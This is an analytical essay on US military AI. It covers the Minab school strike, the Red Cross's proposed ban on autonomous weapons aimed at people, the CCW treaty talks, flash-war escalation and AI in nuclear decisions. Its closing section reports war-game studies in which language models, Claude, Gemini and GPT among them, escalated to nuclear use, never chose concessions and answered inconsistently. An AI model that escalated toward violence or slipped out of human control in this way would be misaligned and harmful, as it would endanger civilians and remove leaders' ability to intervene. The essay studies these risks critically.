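The mistake and the wider problems with targeting predate Hegseth, which also counts against the claim. The analyst's remark got lost in 2019, three years before the Pentagon adopted its plan to reduce civilian harm, and the wrong entry went uncorrected while that work expanded. The Decoder reports that the main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, that its replacement is years late, and that GAO pointed out problems in 2020. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says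 that targeting declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Still, the cuts could have mattered at the last step, when a civilian harm adviser with access to the commander might have objected as the warnings came in. It is reasonable to say that the cuts removed a chance to prevent the strike, but there is no direct evidence that they caused it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the more defensible argument that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That would be a legal failure whether the cause was software, haste or a shortage of staff. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, examined the strike's legality in November, using the evidence available without the Pentagon's report.

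### The senators' letter

The 13 July letter to Hegseth and Admiral Cooper does not mention AI. This was probably deliberate, because five of the 25 Democrats who signed it (Gillibrand, Kelly, Reed, Schiff and Slotkin) had introduced bills on military AI in the previous weeks. The signatories asked whether the databases work together, whether anyone had properly vetted the target, and whether the department has enough targeting staff and "technical safeguards" for a large war. Those questions would cover Maven if it turned out to be involved, without assuming that it was.

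The senators wanted the complete investigation, a public version, a plan to prevent a repetition, and a briefing, all by 20 July. They qualify their claims throughout with phrases such as "if accurate" and "reportedly". The Senate committee's draft defense bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA.

### Records that would decide it

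A few records would probably settle most of the dispute:

- **The target's database entry.** Its history should show when someone first listed the building, what they thought it was, and who last reviewed it.
- **The nomination for this war.** If a planner copied the building from an old war plan, AI did not choose it. If Maven proposed it and no earlier plan included it, the critics who blame AI would have a much stronger case.
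- **Maven's logs.** These could show how the system ranked the building, whether anyone asked Claude about it, and what users saw, including any warning about the age of the data.
- **The warnings and the replies.** The times on these messages would show whether commanders had minutes or weeks to respond. The replies might also explain what "expediency" meant.
- **The vetting and approval file.** A three-star commander usually approves such targets, but the public does not know who approved this one or whether anyone checked it against recent imagery.
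- **Central Command's staffing records.** They could show whether a civilian harm specialist used to review such lists and had lost the job before the strike.

The investigators may already have all of this. A court could also ask for some of it, though the US government would probably resist on grounds of secrecy. Iran says it has filed cases in the United States and four European countries (PressTV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026)). Maven's logs are the least certain to exist in a useful form, since the department could not trace AI's part in its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

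## Autonomous weapons aimed at people

An autonomous weapon selects its own target after launch, unlike the missile that hit the school in Minab, which flew to coordinates that American officers had approved. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning the use of autonomous weapons against people. Campaigners want the same ban, partly for a moral reason that would apply even if the weapons never made a mistake. Some of them also say that the United States is moving towards fully autonomous killing, but no public evidence shows American forces using such a weapon against people, so that claim depends on budgets, plans and speeches.

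### The Red Cross's proposed rules

The fullest statement of the proposal is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper. The organisation wants a treaty with two bans and a set of limits:

1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.
2. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that someone designs or uses to target people directly.
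3. Limits on all other autonomous weapons. These cover the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and they confine the weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. People must also be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

The proposal covers more than AI. A landmine counts as a crude autonomous weapon because a footstep sets it off without anyone choosing the victim. A drone does not count if it only steers itself or stays locked on a target that a person picked. The Red Cross deals with decision-support software like Maven separately, so the proposed treaty would not affect that software.

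The first ban comes largely from existing law, which prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. The Red Cross argues that using a weapon whose output the user cannot foresee is like firing blind. It says this is probably true of complex swarms that use machine learning, because commanders could only predict their behaviour as a set of probabilities. Gunners also work with probabilities, since no one knows exactly where a shell will land, but a shell that misses usually lands near the aim point, while a swarm that goes wrong may attack a different kind of thing altogether.

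The second ban would be new law. In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a draft clause prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC describes its prohibitions as "additional and complementary" to existing humanitarian law. Critics therefore overstate its position if they say it considers every autonomous weapon aimed at people illegal today.

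### Civilians, the wounded and people surrendering

The legal case for the second ban has five steps:

1. The law gives duties to the people who plan and carry out attacks, and they cannot pass those duties on to a machine.
2. Once an autonomous weapon is active, its user does not choose whom it strikes, and probably does not know whom or when.
3. The user therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, for the whole area and the whole time it is active.
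4. A person's legal status can change within seconds, and a general target profile is bad at detecting the change.
5. It is therefore hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

The third step depends on a reading of the law that some lawyers dispute. The Red Cross treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, but acknowledges that others define an attack differently.

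The fourth step is the most important. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer carrying a rifle to guard his animals may look much like a fighter to a sensor. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but their uniforms and body heat stay the same. The law also forbids giving "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A unit that cleared trenches with drones unable to recognise surrender might do this without any commander intending it. In Ukraine, some soldiers have managed to surrender to drones because a human operator was watching through the camera.

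Better recognition software would reduce the risk, but a good test score would not settle the legal question. Suppose a drone spares 95 percent of the wounded or surrendering soldiers it meets. Early in a battle, ten of the 1,000 soldiers in its area might be wounded or surrendering, and it would wrongly attack fewer than one of them on average. By the end, 400 might be, and it would wrongly attack an average of 20. The software's error rate would be the same, but the commander would have needed to anticipate how the battle would change.

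Older weapons have a similar problem. An artillery crew shelling a trench usually cannot see whether someone inside has raised his hands, yet the law does not ban artillery. But the crew chooses the place and moment to fire, using what it knows at the time. A drone differs little from a shell if it searches one trench for two minutes, but much more if it hunts across a town for six hours. Strict limits on time and area might therefore answer much of the legal objection without a complete ban.

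The Red Cross gives two further reasons for a complete ban. Police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify the weapons. The Red Cross bases these predictions on what happened with other weapons.

### The argument from dignity

If a machine became better than a frightened 19-year-old soldier at recognising surrender, the legal argument might support using it. The dignity argument would still apply, because on that view people are wronged when a machine selects them for death, however accurately.

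*The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), a guest post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, makes this case. Owuamanam, who is training to be a Jesuit priest and has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, writes in a personal capacity. In his view, taking a life requires a conscience that understands what is lost. He argues that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon knows that someone may die, but at the moment of killing nobody has chosen that particular death. The victim becomes "a thing to be processed". Owuamanam draws on Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in May, in which the pope warned that delegating decisions on force to machines undermines the moral basis for any war. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for technology that devalues people in this way.

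Many people share this intuition, but it is difficult to apply consistently. Owuamanam objects that the person who authorised the weapon never has to "look the killing in the eye". The same is true of most artillery crews and many high-altitude bomber pilots. A defender of the objection could answer that a gunner at least decides to fire at a particular place at that moment. This difference is real, but smaller than the language of conscience suggests.

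If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them on grounds of dignity would mean accepting some additional deaths. That doesn't make the dignity argument wrong, since many people would oppose torture even if it saved lives. But campaigners rarely have to confront this trade-off, because they also believe the machines would kill more civilians.

Owuamanam himself mixes the two arguments when he compares autonomous weapons to poison. He says the law banned poison because its users cannot predict or contain whom it kills. This argument depends on unpredictability, so it would lose its force if autonomous weapons became reliable. A critic who argues from dignity has to explain what would still be wrong with a reliable weapon.

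### A ship's gun, a tank hunter and a soldier hunter

The Navy's Phalanx gun is an easy case for the Red Cross because it shoots at missiles, usually over open water, with a crew able to stop it. The proposed treaty would restrict weapons like this but not ban them. The argument from dignity hardly applies to destroying a missile. It would apply more strongly if the gun, in automatic mode, fired on an aircraft with a pilot inside.

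A drone that hunts tanks is a harder case. The Red Cross would permit it, within limits, because a tank is a "military objective by nature", a category that also includes warships and military radars. A tank remains a military vehicle, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning can be civilian again by the afternoon, so the drone is much less likely to hit something civilian.

But a tank has a crew, who may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the drone may not be able to tell. The difference between targeting tanks and targeting soldiers is therefore partly one of degree. In its August paper, the Red Cross compares the risks of hitting a civilian object but does not answer this point about the crew.

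Tanks are an even bigger problem for Owuamanam's argument. If killing is wrong unless someone consciously chooses the particular death, then a drone that picks out a tank also wrongs the tank's crew. Yet he wants to ban only systems designed to target human beings and strictly regulate the rest. He could reply that the crew die because they are operating a weapon, while a soldier targeted directly dies because software has classified a human body as a target. That position is easier to defend, but it bases the objection on how the machine represents people instead of on the absence of conscience in the decision to kill.

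The Red Cross would completely ban the drone that hunts soldiers, and the arguments from legal risk and dignity are both strongest against this weapon. The case for allowing it would be best if it were active for only ten minutes over a trench that civilians had left months ago. The danger to civilians would then be small, but wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be at risk. A government that cared only about the legal risk could reasonably ask for an exception in such cases, but one that accepted the argument from dignity could not.

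A flat ban would be easier to teach to soldiers than a rule about trenches and minutes, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing either, because the same airframe might attack tanks or soldiers depending on its software, and some weapons can switch between remote control and autonomous operation.

### The appeal of 25 August

On 25 August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their 2023 call for a treaty on autonomous weapons (UN Information Service, 2026). They wrote that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people on their own. They urged governments to start negotiations immediately, citing fast technical progress, a widening gap between weapons and law, and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's mistakes.

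"Dangerously close" is a warning about the direction of events. At the briefing, Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on arms, said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target people, but he called this the observed trajectory. He also said the Red Cross wanted to ban only the most dangerous kinds.

Guterres and Spoljaric name no country in the appeal, though people sometimes quote such warnings against Washington. The International Committee of the Red Cross also names none in its August working paper or in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a short paper it wrote for governments in June. At the briefing, Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, a UN disarmament official, said the risks were global and not specific to any one conflict. Anyone who presents the appeal as a judgment on US policy is therefore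 drawing their own inference.

Documents alone support a narrower criticism, that American policy falls short of the Red Cross's proposal. The Red Cross would prohibit every autonomous weapon aimed at people, but the Pentagon's directive lets senior officials approve one. The policy of any other government that has not ruled out such weapons also falls short.

### Reported use in Libya and Ukraine

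In Libya in 2020, a drone that circles before diving onto its target (a loitering munition) reportedly attacked retreating fighters without anyone authorising the specific strike. Owuamanam concludes that an autonomous weapon has already attacked people once. Gisel said only that there was no confirmed evidence of such an attack, so the two disagree mainly about how much weight to give an unconfirmed report.

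In the best-documented recent case, a small winged Russian drone called a Molniya ("Lightning") killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and people who examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone towards a particular gas station. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), onboard software then selected propane tanks as the target, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed the tanks and hit a wall, and the explosion killed people sheltering nearby.

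Ukrainian investigators found a cheap Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna in the drone's wreckage, so nobody could have been steering it at the end. They also examined the remains of drones from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Many outlets ran the story, but they were mostly repeating one newspaper's investigation. That investigation relied heavily on Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The physical evidence still makes this case stronger than the report from Libya.

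The software was targeting tanks of gas, however, not people, and the victims died because it missed. The attack would break other rules in the Red Cross's proposal, because a gas station is not a military objective by nature and civilians were present. Gisel and Régimbal did not comment on the case when asked about it in August. Régimbal said that AI can be part of an autonomous weapon but is not the same thing.

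The case is also weak evidence about the United States, because both the drone and the decision to use it were Russian. But it shows that a military can add this kind of targeting to a cheap aircraft using parts sold to hobbyists. American engineers could presumably do the same, so technical difficulty is unlikely to delay the Pentagon for long.

### Whether the United States is sliding towards autonomous killing

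In March Human Rights Watch wrote of the US military's "dangerous slide toward fully autonomous killing". To support this claim, critics need evidence that the military is moving towards letting machines choose whom to kill, even if none do so yet. But most of what they cite concerns drones and autonomy in general.

The most striking evidence is the Pentagon's proposed budget of about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly 4 percent of the $1.5 trillion it wants for defense in 2027. That is far more than a research project would need, and if Congress agreed, the department could buy autonomous systems in very large numbers. But the budget total does not show whether people or machines will select targets. A drone that flies itself to a place and waits for a person to pick a target is not an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross's definition, and neither is an unmanned supply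 boat.

Autonomous Warfare Command is evidence of a long-term commitment to autonomous warfare. Hegseth first told the House Armed Services Committee about a "sub-unified command", which would sit beneath an existing headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 30 September he had expanded the plan. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy. Hegseth also announced new military job categories so that people could make a career of autonomous warfare. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing these changes.

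Hegseth presented the command as a response to drone warfare and AI-assisted targeting. However, officials use "autonomous" loosely for many kinds of unmanned systems. One aim in the mission statement that Vincent obtained is "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with inexpensive ones. The statement contains nothing about machines selecting people, or about any limit on their doing so.

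Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch puts more weight on Hegseth's attitude. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she says that focusing only on "maximum lethality" is incompatible with protecting civilians. Hegseth has also complained of "stupid rules of engagement". These remarks are reasonable grounds for worrying about how he would use a new weapon, but he could want maximum lethality and still want a soldier to aim every shot. Coyle claims only that the world is "inching closer" to losing human control.

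A better argument for a slide rests on the limits of remote control, not on what Hegseth thinks. Remotely controlled drones need a radio link, which enemies can jam. They also need operators, so a force that wants to fly 10,000 at once has to find thousands of pilots or let each pilot handle many drones. Letting the software finish the attack solves both problems. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna, so there was no control link to jam. An American commander with a large fleet of drones would feel the same pressure, especially after losing contact with them in battle.

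That pressure applies first to attacks on vehicles, radars and other equipment, which are easier for software to recognise and more valuable to destroy. It could later extend to soldiers, but under the current directive senior officials would have to approve an autonomous weapon meant for people, and there is no public record that they have done so. Even the activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few instances.

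The documents therefore support the claim that the United States is preparing for much more autonomy in war. The claim that it is heading for machines that choose which people to kill is still an inference, though not an absurd one. The yearly reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons could help test it if they included the number of approved weapons that may target people. A Pentagon contract for software that recognises individual soldiers and attacks without an operator's approval would be much better evidence than the size of the budget.

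### The American objections to a treaty

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. At the review conference in November, the United States said it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

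Trump argued in his June order that AI can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians, and American diplomats made a similar argument in these talks as early as 2018. If that is right, a broad treaty could delay weapons that save lives. Hegseth's warnings about rivals suggest another objection, that the United States would obey a treaty while others cheated. Inspectors would struggle to catch the cheating because they can't see a drone's software from the outside.

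The precision argument works best for weapons that attack equipment, and the Red Cross would not ban those if people could predict what they would do. For a weapon that targets soldiers, the Pentagon would need to show that the weapon can recognise when they are wounded or surrendering, and no such test results are public. The objection about cheating is stronger, but the Red Cross points out that countries banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use had spread. Those lasers may have been easier to give up because armies had other ways to fight, while autonomy is useful for almost everything a drone does.

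### The review conference in November

Supporters of a treaty could cite broad backing among states. The UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and another by 164 to 6 a year later. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW start work on a protocol.

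*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was cut back. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, diplomats had bracketed every operative part of the proposal as disputed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

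Governments gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

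Løvold blames both powers in his headline, but in his account of the last night, Russia refused the word "negotiate". He says the United States had joined Russia in weakening the text that week and in September, when the expert group adopted its report. ABC News likewise attributes the obstruction largely to Russia, while reporting that both countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons. Critics can fairly say that Washington helped prevent a mandate for a treaty, but not that it did so alone.

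The American delegation also did not reject a treaty limited to weapons that target people, because no such treaty was under discussion. The ban on targeting people was already missing from the expert group's draft in August, so the Red Cross asked diplomats to add it. American opposition to the wider talks is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon wants such weapons, and asking US officials directly about that ban would reveal more.

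Any country can still block a binding text in 2028, so Løvold says governments serious about a treaty should pursue it elsewhere. Coyle points to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated without some of the main military powers, and says those powers "eventually abide by" the new norms. But the United States joined neither treaty, and it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

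## Escalation, arms racing and nuclear risk

Most of the treaty debate concerns what autonomous weapons might do to the people they attack. Arms control specialists also worry about how these weapons and the software behind them might affect a crisis between armed states. They warn that the American AI push could lead to automated forces on two sides reacting to each other faster than leaders can step in, starting a "flash war". They also warn that American haste could lead rivals to cut their own safeguards, and that AI could influence decisions about nuclear weapons even if a person still gives the order. No flash war has happened, so much of the evidence consists of analogies and simulations.

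### How a flash war could start

In a hypothetical case, two countries, A and B, patrol the same strait with drone boats. Both navies have set their boats to return fire without human approval.

1. *02:00:00.* A faulty sensor makes one of A's boats register a harmless turn as an attack. It fires and sinks one of B's boats.
2. *02:00:20.* B's control software marks every A boat in range as hostile, and B's boats sink four of them.
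3. *02:01.* A's software classifies the four losses as a planned offensive. It sends drones against the coastal radar that guides B's boats.
4. *02:03.* The radar goes dark. B also used it to watch for missiles aimed at its nuclear bases.
5. *02:10.* Both leaders get their first reports. A's president hears that B has sunk four boats, and B's president hears that A has blinded part of the country's missile warning. Neither hears about the faulty sensor, because nobody has found it yet.

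Neither leader has decided anything so far, but both now have to decide in a hurry, with a false idea of who started it.

Besides speed, a flash war requires rules that answer each attack with a larger one, and weapons with enough reach to carry out those responses. Suppose each automated response takes τ seconds and leaders need *T* seconds to step in. The machines then make *n* = *T*/τ responses first. If each response uses *g* times as much force as the attack it answers, the last uses *g*^*n* times as much as the original attack. With ten minutes for the leaders and 20 seconds per response, *n* is 30. If *g* is 1.2, force grows about 237-fold before anyone intervenes. If *g* is 0.8, it shrinks to about a thousandth, and the incident dies out before leaders could have ended it.

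Current American policy would probably allow part of this sequence. The Pentagon's directive does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend drones, so an American boat that returned fire might need no special approval. Drones that selected a coastal radar as a target by themselves would need that review. Requiring a person to approve each strike would hardly slow the exchange if that person decided in a few seconds, so a flash war could also happen between two forces that keep humans in the loop.

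The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, published a warning of this second kind in May. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) argues that conventional fighting "can rapidly snowball into a nuclear crisis" as small escalations and misjudgments add up. Getto fears that officers will defer to confident-sounding software they cannot question. He does not mention the January memo, and he bases his account of the policy mainly on the dispute with Anthropic. The Center states that the views are the author's, so the article is not evidence of its official position.

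Hiebert makes a stronger claim in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He writes that without shared limits on autonomous weapons, an escalatory spiral "will likely soon follow", but he gives no basis for the timing. He quotes the memo on removing barriers and on using AI agents for "kill chain execution", but neither passage concerns how American forces would respond to an opponent's machines.

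### Stock markets and false alarms

The term "flash war" echoes the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A fund company had set a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts, then sold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Dow Jones index briefly fell about 9 percent below its opening level. An automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and the market soon recovered most of the loss.

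This shows that interacting programs can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. Trading orders arrive in thousandths of a second, while boats and drones take minutes to reach a target, so people have more time to notice a problem in war. But the harm would be harder to stop or reverse. The exchange could halt all trading at once, and officials later cancelled the most absurd trades. No comparable authority could halt two hostile navies or undo the sinking of a ship.

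The other common analogy is the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. The Irregular Warfare Center recounts that early-warning satellites registered sunlight on clouds as a missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alert false and reported a malfunction, partly because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real American first strike to involve far more.

Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person with time and doubts can catch a machine's mistake. It is weaker evidence about a flash war, because no second machine was reacting to the first. Supporters of AI can also cite it, because a warning system that could recognise sunlight on clouds would not have raised the false alarm.

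### Whether American haste makes rivals less careful

The arms-race argument has four steps:

1. The United States fields military AI quickly and announces that it intends to dominate.
2. Rival governments cannot see the Pentagon's test results, so they plan for American systems that work.
3. They conclude that careful testing would leave them behind, and they test less.
4. American officials cite the rivals' progress as a reason to go faster still.

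Both sides then have less reliable weapons, and neither has gained a lead.

The memo supports only the first step. In it, Hegseth says that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future". The phrase "AI arms race" appears once, in an instruction about making software components easy to replace. These passages show that he believes there is a race and wants to win it, but not how China or Russia has responded.

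The critics mostly support their warnings of an arms race with rhetoric. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite the memo accurately on waivers and speed, but they cite no document for "the danger of an accelerated AI arms race". In February, they wrote in Inkstick that Hegseth's haste raised serious questions about that danger. By April, they were writing in The Nation (2026) that it would "almost certainly" lead to such a race. An article from the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute bases a similar argument on the memo's phrases "AI-first" and "military AI dominance", but these only state goals.

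Hiebert has more evidence, but some of it counts against him. He quotes Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, who told Foreign Policy that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom" and predicted that rival countries would feel the effects too. Hiebert also describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military purchasing requests since 2022. The researchers found prototypes for piloting unmanned combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets, and suggested that China's leaders want automation partly because they distrust their own officers. That buying began years before Hegseth's memo, and the leaders' distrust of their officers is a domestic motive rather than a response to Washington.

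China may still have been reacting to earlier American programs, and the memo may speed up its response. The war in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, is a more obvious cause of Russia's experiments with AI-guided drones. None of these four articles cites a Chinese or Russian official who shortened a test or dropped a safeguard because of the 2026 policy. The argument needs evidence such as a Chinese order that relaxed testing after January and mentioned the Pentagon's 30-day target.

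The third step is also logically weak. If hurried testing produces bad weapons, a sensible rival would let the United States hurry and keep testing its own weapons carefully. The argument works only if rivals believe or fear that speed brings an advantage. Hegseth evidently believes it does, so his counterparts may believe it too.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also warn in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would cheat on a treaty. Their warning does not address the narrower complaint about haste, because the Pentagon could test its own systems more thoroughly without any promise from China.

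Governments can also reduce the danger by talking to each other. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, the association's director, Daryl Kimball (2026), urged Trump and Xi Jinping to use their September summit to open talks on nuclear risk and military AI. After the summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In the imaginary strait, A could use such a channel to tell B about the faulty sensor, provided that A had found the fault and B believed the report.

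### How AI could shape a nuclear decision

Few people propose letting a computer launch nuclear weapons. The more realistic worry is that AI would shape the decision before it reached the president:

1. Software combines satellite, radar and other data into a picture of what an enemy is doing.
2. Another program drafts a list of possible responses and recommends targets.
3. The president has only minutes to choose, because a missile can cross from Russia in about half an hour and from a submarine in less.
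4. The president picks an option from the list.

Even when a person makes the decision, software may have determined what the president believes and which options are on the list. Kimball fears that such lists would leave out "creative, human-centered solutions", such as waiting or calling the other side. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first leader, has warned that combining data in this way may give leaders false confidence. His objection carries some weight because he spent years bringing AI into the Pentagon. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that launch decisions should remain with human leaders alone.

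AI could also raise nuclear risk from outside the command system, in ways that a ban on AI in launch decisions would not prevent. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a July speech to a conference of Nobel laureates, describes two. First, AI might become good at tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that feared losing them might then build more, or plan to fire its missiles early in a crisis. Second, when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment such as radar, an attack on it meant to win a small battle can look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

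Kimball adds in his September article that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in this way during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he gives no details. If he is right, such attacks can happen, but they need not lead to nuclear war, since the fighting stopped within days.

### Launch authority and Project Grant

The public text of the January memo does not change who can launch nuclear weapons or how, and the word "nuclear" does not appear in its six pages. The classified annex could address the subject.

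Hegseth's memo uses the word "deterrence" once, in the description of Project Grant. Department of War officials are to transform deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo doesn't explain the project further. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing an opponent that it would fail or cost too much, and countries can do this with troops or sanctions, not only nuclear weapons. Hegseth lists Project Grant under intelligence, so it may be software for predicting and measuring how a rival reacts to ship movements, cyber operations or other pressure.

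If so, the project would still deserve scrutiny, because an analyst who wants "interpretable results" has to put pressure on a rival and watch what happens, and the rival may mistake the experiment for the start of an attack. But this is a guess based on one vague sentence, so critics cannot cite Project Grant as evidence that the Pentagon is putting AI into nuclear decisions.

The clearest public connection between the 2026 policy and the nuclear command is a statement, quoted by Kimball, from Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command. Correll told a House subcommittee in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", and linked this to the department's drive for an "AI-first" workforce. The use he described, analysis of large amounts of data, belongs to the first step towards a nuclear decision and not to the later ones.

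Klare goes further, writing in *The Nation* in March that the Pentagon is integrating AI into "every aspect" of the nuclear command system, which it is modernising at an estimated cost of $154 billion over ten years. He expects AI to track incoming missiles and to generate possible American responses. He attributes this to unclassified sources but does not name them, and he does not mention the January memo. His most concrete evidence comes from the Anthropic negotiations, when Emil Michael asked Dario Amodei whether the company would object to Claude helping to shoot down missiles in a nuclear war, and Amodei reportedly said it would not. Shooting down missiles is a defensive task, so the exchange is weak evidence about who would choose a counterattack.

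### War games played by language models

Klare also writes that language models tend to favour escalation in war games, including hasty use of nuclear weapons. Several experiments support this claim, though the evidence from a recent one is more mixed.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the design of the best-known early war game, from 2024. Researchers had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The 2025 paper reports that repeating the game with two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation. This suggests that escalation depends a good deal on how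 people set up the model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play a more complex game. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower in a scenario loosely based on the Cold War. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player was told of the change. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in all.

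| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

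Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. The result is still relevant to the flash-war argument, because a crisis between fast-moving forces would also involve time pressure.

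*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, found much more restraint. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

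Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and its results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent of Payne's games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design of Payne's game, which gave the model an opponent, a memory of past betrayals and the possibility of losing.

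The inconsistency of the models' answers may matter more than the averages. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (about 31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Jensen and colleagues note that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. They also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

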